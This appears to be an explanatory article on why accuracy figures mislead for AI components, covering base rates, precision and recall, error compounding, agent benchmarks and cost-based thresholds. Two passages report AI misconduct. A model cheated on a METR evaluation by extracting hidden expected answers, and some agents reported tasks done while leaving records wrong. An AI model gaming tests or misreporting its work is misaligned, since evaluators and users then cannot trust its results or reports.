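# Why accuracy percentages mislead for AI components, and how the cost of failure should set the acceptable error rate

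## What does "98% accurate" mean?

In machine learning, accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct on a given set of cases. The error rate is one minus accuracy, so a model that is 98% accurate has a 2% error rate. Accuracy is often the default measure of a model's quality, as Google notes in its guidance for developers, and vendors advertise it. Whether a 2% error rate is good enough depends on what the errors cost, which accuracy does not measure.

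The question comes up whenever a model is a component of a larger system, so that other software or people act on its output. For example, a shop's search box might use fuzzy search, which tolerates misspellings, so a customer who types "blutooth hedphones" still finds headphones. A payroll component reads timesheets and calculates what a company owes each employee, and the company pays those amounts by bank transfer. Both components could be 98% accurate, but few people would find that equally acceptable for both.

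The same model can also score very differently on different sets of test cases. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against Workado, a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the complaint, the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose content in independent testing, little better than a coin toss. The FTC alleged that the underlying model's training had suited it only to academic writing. The agency's final order bars Workado from making such claims without competent and reliable evidence.

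NIST, the US standards institute, advises evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are reporting. According to Executive Gov, NIST's framework distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from estimated accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. A buyer usually wants the second figure.

### Two kinds of error

Many components decide which cases call for some action, and they can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a case that the component flags or matches but should have left alone. A false negative is a case that it should have flagged or matched but missed. For the search box, a false positive is a phone charger among the results for headphones, and a false negative is the pair of headphones the customer wanted but never saw. If the payroll component decides which hours count as overtime, a false positive pays overtime to someone who did not work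 it, and a false negative withholds it from someone who did.

Accuracy adds the two kinds of error together. Two other measures keep them apart:

- Precision is the share of flagged cases that the component was right to flag. False positives lower it.
- Recall is the share of the cases it should have flagged that it did flag. False negatives lower it.

The base rate also matters a great deal. It is the proportion of all cases that the component is meant to detect, such as the proportion of payments that are fraudulent or of emails that are spam.

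### Three detectors with the same accuracy

Suppose a bank processes 10,000 payments, of which 200 are fraudulent, a base rate of 2%. Detector A catches 190 of the frauds and wrongly flags 190 good payments. Detector B catches 10 frauds and wrongly flags 10 good payments. Detector C never flags anything, so it could be a single line of code.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
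| Frauds caught (true positives) | 190 | 10 | 0 |
| Frauds missed (false negatives) | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Good payments flagged (false positives) | 190 | 10 | 0 |
| Good payments let through (true negatives) | 9,610 | 9,790 | 9,800 |
| Total errors | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% | undefined (no flags) |
| Recall | 95% | 5% | 0% |

Detectors A and C are both 98% accurate, although A finds nearly all the fraud and C finds none. A and B also have the same precision, since half of each one's flags are correct, so only recall distinguishes them.

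The tie has a simple explanation. Detector C's accuracy is just the share of good payments, which is one minus the base rate. Any other detector starts from that figure, gains one correct answer for each fraud it catches and loses one for each good payment it flags:

accuracy = (1 − base rate) + (true positives − false positives) ÷ all cases

A and B each raise exactly as many false alarms as they catch frauds, so the second term is zero for both. A detector can therefore beat C on accuracy only if more than half of its flags are right. A detector that caught 190 frauds but raised 400 false alarms would score 95.9% and rank below C, although a bank might prefer it, depending on how much a missed fraud costs compared with a false alarm.

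Because frauds make up only 2% of the cases, catching all of them instead of none raises accuracy by just two percentage points. On a test set with equal numbers of frauds and good payments, A would score about 96.5%, B about 52.4% and C 50%, if each still caught the same share of frauds and flagged the same share of good payments. This is why Google accepts accuracy as a coarse measure for balanced data but advises against it where one class is rare. The effect is known as the accuracy paradox.

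Precision also changes with the base rate, and much more visibly. If fraud falls to 20 payments in 10,000, and detector A still catches 95% of frauds and flags about 1.9% of good payments, it will catch 19 frauds and raise about 193 false alarms. Its precision drops from 50% to about 9%, while its accuracy stays at 98%.

The same thing happens with real payments. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Classification Models*, a lecture at Stanford University, used a set of 59,054 card transactions, 2,119 of them fraudulent. Calling every transaction normal is 96.4% accurate. Sun's model, which classifies a transaction by looking at the five most similar ones, was 97.2% accurate, less than one percentage point better. Its precision was 83.5% and its recall was 28.1%, which means it missed 1,524 of the 2,119 frauds. These figures are probably optimistic, because Sun computed them on the transactions the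 model had learned from. On held-out transactions, its accuracy was 96.8%.

### The regulator's spam filter

The common class can also be the one the component is looking for. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, gave an example in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), which is now under review. If 90% of the emails reaching an inbox are spam, a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate, but no genuine email gets through.

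The ICO concludes that overall accuracy is "not a particularly useful measure" and recommends alternatives including precision and recall. These can also mislead, as the ICO's own example shows. The filter that labels everything as spam has a recall of 100%, because it misses no spam, and a precision of 90%, because nine in ten of its flags are right. But its false positive rate, the share of genuine emails that it flags, is also 100%. None of these figures is safe to interpret without the base rate.

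The guidance also tells organisations to decide which errors to avoid according to how severe the consequences are. In its example of a program that filters job applications, a false positive wastes some of the employer's and an unqualified candidate's time on an interview, while a false negative denies a qualified candidate the chance of a job. It warns that some tasks, such as judging whether a post is offensive, may have no objectively right answers, in which case high accuracy means agreement with the average opinion of the people who labelled the test data.

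### An old criticism

Weather forecasters had this argument more than a century before machine learning researchers did. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools them into one table. Out of 2,803 forecasts, Finley predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He missed another 23 tornadoes. The remaining 2,680 forecasts correctly predicted no tornado, so 96.6% of all his forecasts were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. By the measures above, Finley's precision was 28% and his recall 55%, which made his forecasts much more useful than Gilbert's strategy, though much less impressive than the 96.6% suggests.

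Gilbert proposed replacements for the percentage, and the philosopher C. S. Peirce did the same that November. Peirce's measure is equivalent to recall minus the false positive rate. It gives Finley 0.523 and the three fraud detectors about 0.93, 0.05 and 0, so it does distinguish the detectors. Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks may be the first analytical treatment of what a forecast is worth. The army stopped forecasting tornadoes in 1887 because of the forecasts' expected harm rather than their accuracy. According to NOAA's *Our Stories*, it believed that predicting tornadoes would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes themselves.

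*The Case against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms* (Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi, 1998) was an early and direct statement of this argument in machine learning. Researchers at the time commonly ranked induction algorithms, which are programs that learn a rule from examples, by their accuracy on a shared collection of data sets. The paper re-examined this practice with standard algorithms and data sets, and found serious reason to doubt the conclusions people drew from it. It recommended ROC analysis instead. An ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the user varies the detector's threshold for flagging, so it shows every trade-off between the two that the detector offers.

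In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett identified two assumptions behind ranking classifiers by accuracy. The first is that the classes are fairly balanced and will stay that way. With 999 ordinary cases for every unusual one, always answering "ordinary" is 99.9% accurate, and a learning algorithm may struggle to do better. They reported that ratios of about a hundred to one were common in fraud detection and that ratios above a million to one had occurred elsewhere. The second assumption is that both kinds of error are equally serious. Their counterexample is mushroom picking, where mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is far worse than the reverse. They found it hard to think of any field in which the two errors would matter equally.

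The blog post *ROC vs. Accuracy vs. AROC*, which summarises a discussion with Provost, lists several merits of accuracy. People understand it immediately. It is statistically stable, whereas an ROC curve becomes unreliable when one class has very few cases. It measures the decisions that a classifier actually makes, and it extends easily to more than two classes and to errors with different costs. The last point seems to me the important one for critics and defenders alike, because counting errors is a reasonable way to begin but causes problems when every error counts the same.

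The criticism still applies to better models. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes the same "accuracy trap" in data on credit-card defaults and bank marketing. The trap also affects language models that judge other models' outputs. Test sets for safety are often heavily imbalanced, and *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that a judge can score well on them by always giving the more common verdict. No single number is an obvious replacement for accuracy. The F1 score, an average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low, is a popular candidate, but *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that earlier studies found F1 misleading too when the imbalance is strong.

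### What the percentage omits

A figure of 98% omits four things people need to know when deciding whether to use a component. The most basic is the number of errors, which depends on how many cases the component handles. A 2% error rate means one error in 50 searches, or 200 in 10,000 payments.

The figure also doesn't show which kind of error to expect. Detector A's 200 errors are nearly all false alarms, so a bank using it would need more staff to answer the phone. Detector B's are nearly all missed frauds, so the bank would need a larger budget for refunds.

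An accuracy percentage also leaves out how harmful each error is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. A success rate counts a harmless formatting mistake and the deletion of someone's files as one failure each. It also doesn't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random, though a user can work around predictable failures. The paper therefore scores the severity of violations separately from their frequency. It also keeps safety out of its overall reliability score, because an average could hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%.

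Finally, an accuracy figure doesn't show whether anyone will notice the errors. Somebody has already marked the right answers in a test set, but nobody does this in daily use, where some errors are much easier to notice than others. When a detector blocks a good payment, the customer calls to complain, but a missed fraud prompts no call at the time. Detector B lets 9,980 payments through, 190 of them fraudulent, and those 190 look like the rest in the bank's records until an account holder reads a statement closely.

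## How many wrong results does a 2% error rate produce?

The simplest estimate is the number of results multiplied by the error rate. A company that pays 500 people every month makes 6,000 payments a year, so a payroll component with a 2% error rate gets about 120 of them wrong. A search engine that answers 5 trillion queries a year at the same error rate gets 100 billion wrong, or about 11 million an hour.

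Multiplying an error rate by a volume works only if both numbers describe the same thing. Multiplying an error rate per field by a number of documents gives the wrong answer, and so does applying an error rate from hard questions to easy ones. Errors also compound when each result feeds into the next.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure their accuracy. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, The Star's reprint of the Times article, reports that Oumi tested 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Overviews were correct 85% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so the article estimated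 that the Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour.

Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million an hour. But this assumes that every search produces an Overview, and that Overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on Oumi's.

The first assumption is false. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for only 13.7% of them. Trending queries aren't typical, though, and more than half of these were about sport. Google showed an Overview for 64.7% of the queries that began with a question word and 9.5% of the rest. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also found that questions got Overviews more often, using real searches from March 2025. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google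 AI Search* (2026) got Overviews for 97% of its 499 English queries.

Two companies that track search results give figures in between. In July 2026 Similarweb put the share at about 43% and Semrush at about 48%, as reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). The count changes accordingly:

| Share of searches with an Overview | Wrong answers per hour, if 9% are wrong |
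|---|---|
| 100% (the implicit assumption) | 51 million |
| 48% (Semrush) | 25 million |
| 43% (Similarweb) | 22 million |
| 13.7% (Xu and colleagues) | 7 million |

Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, uses the same study to arrive at 600 million wrong answers a day, or 25 million an hour. A 9% error rate gives the same figure if about half of all searches show an Overview, so "tens of millions" an hour is plausible for mid-2026, provided the 9% is right.

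The 9% figure is harder to defend. Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of short factual questions with known answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI selected questions that at least one AI model had already failed. A Google spokesperson objected that the benchmark contains incorrect answers and that the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google".

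The complaint about incorrect answers is probably less serious than the one about unrepresentative questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their usual result on Google's own corrected version of the benchmark. An error of three points would change the 51 million to between 34 and 68 million. The questions are unrepresentative because few people search for facts that someone chose for their difficulty. The error rate on ordinary searches may well be lower, but the study can't show by how much. Testing more questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because with 4,326 searches, chance alone shifts the result by less than one point either way.

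Oumi also repeated a search several times if no Overview appeared at first, so its test doesn't measure how often people see one. It used another AI model to mark the answers, and people checked only a small sample of the marks.

The number of wrong answers can also rise while the error rate falls. Similarweb's figure for the share of searches that show an AI Overview rose from about 15% to 43% in what Search Engine Roundtable calls a short period. If the error rate fell from 15% to 9% over the same time, the number of wrong answers would still have risen from about 13 million to 22 million an hour.

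These counts don't measure how much harm the errors did. One Overview in The Star's article gave the year Bob Marley's home became a museum as 1987 instead of 1986. Another, generated after Hulk Hogan had died, said there were no credible reports of his death. A dangerous answer to a medical question would also count as one error. The counts also don't show whether a court would hold Google liable, or whether people would have done better without the Overview, a comparison The Decoder notes is missing from the study.

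It also doesn't show how many people noticed the errors. The man who asked about Hogan saw a contradictory headline just below the Overview, but others may not look that far. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* found that people who see an Overview are less likely to click on a result and more likely to end their session.

### Fields and documents

Suppose a component reads invoices with 20 fields each, such as the date, the supplier and the amount due, and gets 99% of fields right. If errors in different fields are independent, the chance that a whole invoice is right is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so nearly one invoice in five contains an error. At 98% per field, only 67% of invoices are fully correct. To get 98% of invoices fully correct, the component would need to read about 99.9% of fields correctly.

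Assuming that errors are independent gives a result close to the worst case here. At 99% accuracy, a batch of 10,000 invoices with 20 fields each has 2,000 wrong fields. Independent errors would make about 1,820 invoices wrong. If every wrong field is on a different invoice, 2,000 invoices are wrong and 80% are right. If the errors are all on badly scanned invoices where every field is wrong, only 100 invoices are wrong and 99% are right. A vendor could quote 99% accuracy per field in all three cases, so a buyer who cares about whole invoices should ask for the accuracy per invoice.

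The Overviews study shows how far apart such figures can be for the same system in the same test. Oumi reports that 91% of the Gemini 3 Overviews contained the correct answer. An Overview usually makes other claims too, and the cited sources supported 67% of all claims. Only 39% of Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

If every Overview made just three claims, each with an independent 67% chance of being supported, about 30% of Overviews would be fully supported, and the share would be lower for longer ones. The actual share is 39%, so the unsupported claims probably cluster in some Overviews and leave others with none.

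Xu and colleagues found a much lower rate of unsupported claims, 11% of 98,020, with about 13 claims per Overview. They used different queries and compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages, while Oumi used only the passages that Google's links pointed to. Unsupported claims are not necessarily false. The sources contradicted 2.7% of all the claims in Xu and colleagues' data and disagreed with each other about another 1.4%. The remaining unsupported claims, 7.0% of the total, didn't appear in the text of the sources.

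### Chains of steps

A wrong date on an invoice leaves the other 19 fields usable. In a chain, each step uses the result of the previous one, so an early error can spoil everything after it. An AI agent that changes a hotel booking has to find the right customer, read the cancellation policy, work out the fee and update the record. If it finds the wrong customer, completing the other steps correctly makes the error worse, because the agent then changes the wrong person's booking.

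If every step has to be right, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the arithmetic is the same as for fields:

chance that the whole chain is right = (accuracy per step)^(number of steps)

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

A component that is right 98% of the time completes a 50-step chain without an error about one time in three. To get the whole chain right 98% of the time, each step would need to be about 99.96% accurate, which is about one error in 2,500 steps.

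These figures are useful as a warning but often wrong as a forecast, because real chains break the assumptions.

### Correction, retries and shared causes

If a check after each step catches and fixes half of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 1%, and a 50-step chain succeeds 61% of the time instead of 36%. Catching and fixing nine errors in ten raises this to 90%. Software often provides such checks automatically, for instance when a program fails to run or a database rejects an impossible date, but neither of these checks catches an amount that is wrong but plausible.

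Retries can help even more. If a step fails 2% of the time and a second attempt fails independently at the same rate, both fail only 0.04% of the time, and the 50-step chain succeeds 98% of the time. But this works only if the first failure is detected and the first attempt did nothing irreversible. Retrying a bank transfer that did go through pays the employee twice.

The second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose that half of the 2% comes from chance and half from causes that recur every time, such as an ambiguous instruction or a date format the model always misreads. Retries remove nearly all the chance failures and none of the others, so the error rate falls to about 1% and stays there, however many times the component retries. Asking the model to check its own work has the same limitation, because whatever caused the mistake may also keep the model from noticing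 it.

Shared causes have the opposite effect on a chain that runs only once. If one cause makes all 50 steps fail together in 2% of runs, and nothing else goes wrong, the whole chain is right 98% of the time rather than 36%. But the failures come in batches. A payroll component that misreads one client's timesheets may be wrong for that client's entire staff on the same day, even if it is right for every other client.

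### Agents on repeated runs

Researchers can see how much failures cluster by giving an agent the same tasks many times. They report pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the share on which all k succeed. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works. Pass^k is more relevant for an agent that handles customers unattended.

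In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking, refunding an order or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times. The test checked the final state of the company's records, so an agent couldn't pass just by saying it had finished.

| Model | Average success per attempt | All 20 attempts succeed |
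|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 are nine percentage points apart in how often they succeed on a single attempt, and thirty points apart in how often they succeed on all twenty. Both succeed on all twenty far more often than they would if attempts were independent. Claude Opus 5 did so on 241 of the 507 tasks, and succeeded on about 36% of attempts at the other 266. If it had an independent 66.5% chance on every attempt at every task, it would succeed on all twenty for only about 0.03% of tasks. A company that could identify the 241 tasks could give the agent only those, although 20 successes in a row don't rule out a failure rate of several percent.

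Given 20 attempts per task, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of tasks, compared with 52% on a single attempt. It failed all 20 times on the other 11% or so, which would almost never happen if each attempt were an independent coin toss. To benefit from retries, a company would need to tell the successful attempts from the failed ones, but Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the records. In about 10% of failures, averaged across models, the agent made a change successfully but left the records in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting that the job was done.

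Other recent benchmarks show similar gaps over fewer attempts. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), where agents deal with simulated customers who express emotions, the strongest agents solved only about a third of tasks in all three trials. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on incomplete or ambiguous instructions. In one condition, two models each succeeded at least once on 49.0% of tasks, but one succeeded all three times on 25.5% and the other on 31.3%.

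Consistency has improved slowly. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, five times on each task. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, so the score has to be read alongside accuracy. Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

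Overall reliability, which in this work also includes robustness and how well an agent predicts its own failures, improved only slightly over 24 months. It improved moderately on one of the two benchmarks, a set of customer service tasks. The evidence is fairly narrow because it comes from only these two benchmarks, each run with a single software setup, and the customer service benchmark shrank from 50 tasks to 26 after other researchers found errors in the rest.

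### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

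The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), reports that METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5, released in 2025, was 2 hours 17 minutes, and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The chain formula assumes the same risk of failure in every minute of a task. Starting from the 50% horizon, it gives an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, so GPT-5 failed on short tasks more often than the formula predicts.

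GPT-5's failures also clustered by task. METR found that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Succeeding "half the time" therefore mostly reflects which tasks the model can do, and only partly chance variation between attempts.

More recent models can finish much longer tasks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement.

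Long horizons are difficult to measure. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Task length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in that range, so a small change in its success rate could move the horizon by many minutes.

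METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending a logistic curve, the type METR uses, through GPT-5's two published points gives a rough 98% horizon of just over one minute, compared with more than two hours at 50%. If GPT-6 Astra's working-week horizon is a 50% figure and its curve has the same shape, its 98% horizon would be about 20 minutes.

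## How does the cost of an error set the acceptable error rate?

Suppose that a right output from a component gains its owner an amount V, and a wrong one loses an amount L. With an error rate of e, the average result per output is:

(1 − e) × V − e × L

Using the component pays as long as this is above zero, which means that the error rate has to stay below the break-even error rate:

e < V ÷ (V + L)

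A component that is 98% accurate produces, on average, 49 correct outputs for every error, so it breaks even when the loss from an error (L) is 49 times the value of a correct output (V). Using the component is better than doing nothing if L is smaller than that, but it loses money if L is larger, even though it is nearly always right.

| Cost of an error, as a multiple of the gain from a right output | Break-even error rate |
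|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 49 | 2% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

When the loss from an error (L) is many times the value of a correct result (V), the break-even error rate is roughly V ÷ L, so if L becomes ten times as large, errors have to become about ten times as rare.

V is the average gain from a right output, which may be much less than the value of the outcome the output is meant to bring about. *Minimum Viable Model Estimates for Machine Learning Projects* (Hawkins, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts which customers are about to leave. If keeping a customer is worth $1,000 but only one attempt in five succeeds, a right prediction gains $200 on average. A few expensive errors can dominate L, the average loss from a wrong output. If 99 of every 100 wrong outputs cost $1 each and the other costs $10,000, L is about $101, a hundred times the cost of a typical error.

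A running cost of k per output reduces the break-even limit to (V − k) ÷ (V + L), and most owners want to do better than break even. For a component that flags cases, Hawkins requires the gains from right flags, minus the losses from wrong ones, to reach some minimum. Suppose that a right flag gains $200 and a wrong one wastes $50 on a customer who wasn't leaving. The model then breaks even at a precision of 20%, which is the formula above applied to flags. If the company also wants to make $50,000 from 1,000 right flags, it can have at most 3,000 wrong ones, so the precision has to be at least 25%. A team can do this calculation before it builds anything.

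### Comparison with the existing process

The break-even formula compares the component with doing nothing, but many tasks have to be done anyway. A company that receives invoices has to read them somehow, so the relevant comparison is with how it reads them now. Switching pays if:

new running cost + new error rate × L < old running cost + old error rate × L

Suppose a clerk costs $2.00 per invoice and misreads 1% of them, while a component costs $0.10 and misreads 2%. The component saves $1.90 per invoice but makes one extra error in every 100 invoices. If each error costs L, the extra errors add 0.01 × L per invoice, so the component is cheaper overall when L is less than $190. At $50 per error, the total cost per invoice is $2.50 for the clerk and $1.10 for the component. At $500 per error, it is $7.00 for the clerk and $10.10 for the component. To make this comparison, the company has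 to measure the clerk's error rate as well as the component's.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) compares language models by their total cost per question. This is the error rate times the "price of error", which is the amount a user would pay to avoid one error, plus the running cost and a price for time spent waiting. On hard questions from a mathematics benchmark, models that reason at length before answering made far fewer errors than models that don't, but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. If waiting costs nothing, the extra expense was worthwhile once an error cost more than about 20 cents, although the paper's summary puts this threshold at 1 cent. Redoing a five-minute task costs 20 cents even at a wage of $2.40 an hour. If waiting costs $5 a minute, the threshold rises to about $10.

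Zellinger and Thomson conclude that people automating meaningful work should usually choose the most capable model, because errors cost much more than computing. This seems right for work where an error costs at least several dollars. But their evidence comes only from mathematics questions, and they leave out high-volume uses such as web applications, where waiting is more expensive.

Their estimate of the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis depends heavily on whose losses are counted. They take an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and estimate that roughly one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit. This gives $333 per error, though they also quote a rounder figure of $1,000. Both figures cover only the cost to the doctor or the insurer and leave out the harm to the other 1,499 patients.

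*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares the average cost of getting one correct answer from a model with the cost of a human expert. Zellinger and Thomson object that this assumes repeated attempts are independent. The measure also assumes that a wrong answer costs no more than another attempt, so it suits tasks where someone notices every error before it does harm. Adding the cost of an expert who checks and corrects the work, as *Cost-of-Pass* suggests, makes the comparison more realistic.

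### When to flag a case

A detector needs two costs, one for each kind of error. Suppose that it estimates a probability p that a payment is fraudulent. Letting the payment through costs p × (cost of a false negative) on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false positive). Flagging is cheaper when p is above the decision threshold:

threshold = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

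*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this for the general case, in which correct decisions can also have costs. Standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, so in effect they use a 50% threshold, which is correct only if both errors cost the same. A bank can be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate if approving a fraudulent one would cost more than refusing a legitimate one.

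If a false alarm costs the bank $5 and a missed fraud costs $500, the threshold is 5 ÷ 505, or about 1%. The bank should flag a payment even when it is 98% sure that the payment is genuine. With these costs, the three detectors that tied on accuracy are no longer close:

| | False alarms | Missed frauds | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 190 | 10 | 98% | $5,950 |
| Detector B | 10 | 190 | 98% | $95,050 |
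| Detector C (flags nothing) | 0 | 200 | 98% | $100,000 |
| Flagging everything | 9,800 | 0 | 2% | $49,000 |

Detector C costs almost 17 times as much as detector A. Flagging every payment is only 2% accurate, but it costs about half as much as B or C. No bank could do this in practice, because a false alarm would soon cost more than $5 if customers had one every time they paid. The detector that caught 190 frauds with 400 false alarms costs $7,000, although it ranked below C on accuracy.

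The threshold applies to each payment separately, while precision is an average over all flagged payments. Detector A's precision of 50% is far above 1%, but its threshold may still be wrong. If A can identify unflagged payments with a 3% chance of fraud, flagging them would lower its precision but save the bank money. The threshold works only if the estimated probabilities are calibrated, at least near it. Passing doubtful payments to a person would add a second threshold.

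Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a genuine one loses it $20. Approving a genuine payment earns 2% of its amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a payment if the chance of fraud is above 40% for a $10 payment, about 15% for a $100 payment, or about 4% for a $1,000 payment. The $500 per missed fraud in the table is a simplification, and a bank that knows the amount of each payment can do better by varying the threshold with the amount.

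### Measuring costs from one baseline

Elkan also describes a common mistake in writing down costs. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants comes with a table of costs: 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same amount of money whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The 1 is profit the bank missed, and the table should list that profit as a gain when the bank lends to someone who repays, but it lists 0.

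Elkan checks the table against the bank's accounts. If each of the four outcomes happens once, the bank loses 5 on the defaulter and earns 1 on the good borrower, for a net loss of 4. If it lends to four good borrowers, it earns 4. The two results differ by 8, but the table gives total costs of 6 and 0, which differ by only 6.

This mistake doesn't change which loans the bank should refuse. With a consistent baseline, refusing earns 0, while lending earns 1 if the borrower repays and loses 5 if the borrower defaults, so the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above one in six. The flawed table gives the same threshold but the wrong total, so the bank can't use it to tell whether lending is profitable at all.

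Counting a loss twice is a more serious mistake. If the bank records a loss of 5 for every default and also a gain of 5 for every default it avoids, the threshold falls to one in eleven, and the bank turns away good customers. Elkan recommends measuring gains and losses from the bank's position before the decision, which makes both mistakes easier to avoid.

### Three measures that include costs

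Expected cost is the most direct measure. For two kinds of error, and no cost for right decisions, it is:

expected cost = (cost of a false negative × false negatives + cost of a false positive × false positives) ÷ all cases

Ferrer argues in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) and *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* (2025) that expected cost should be the standard measure for classification. Accuracy is the special case in which every error costs the same. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, is the case in which an error's cost is inversely proportional to the frequency of the true class.

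Ferrer also suggests dividing the expected cost by that of the lowest-cost policy that ignores the input, such as flagging everything. A result above 1 means the owner would be better off without the component. Detector A scores 0.12. Detector B scores 1.94, so at these costs using it is worse than having no detector, even though half of its flags are right.

Ferrer mainly criticises ad hoc alternatives such as the F1 score. Detectors A and B make 200 errors each, but A has an F1 of 0.66 and B has an F1 of 0.09, because F1 favours detectors that flag more cases. That might suit someone who cares more about missed frauds, but Ferrer would rather they gave missed frauds a higher cost, which makes the assumption visible. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) also recommends expected cost for all classification tasks and advises against F-scores.

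Weighted accuracy keeps the familiar scale from 0 to 100%. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, define it as:

weighted accuracy = (w × true positives + (1 − w) × true negatives) ÷ (w × all positives + (1 − w) × all negatives)

Here w is the cost of a false negative divided by the sum of both error costs. If the two costs are equal, weighted accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy. In the paper's example, a false negative costs nine times as much as a false positive, and 20% of cases are positive. A classifier that always answers "negative" is 80% accurate, but its weighted accuracy is about 30%. Another classifier is 65% accurate and has a weighted accuracy of about 71%.

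Net benefit comes from medicine. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) as a way to compare prediction models by their clinical consequences without a full economic analysis. With a decision threshold of t, it is:

net benefit = true positives ÷ all cases − (false positives ÷ all cases) × t ÷ (1 − t)

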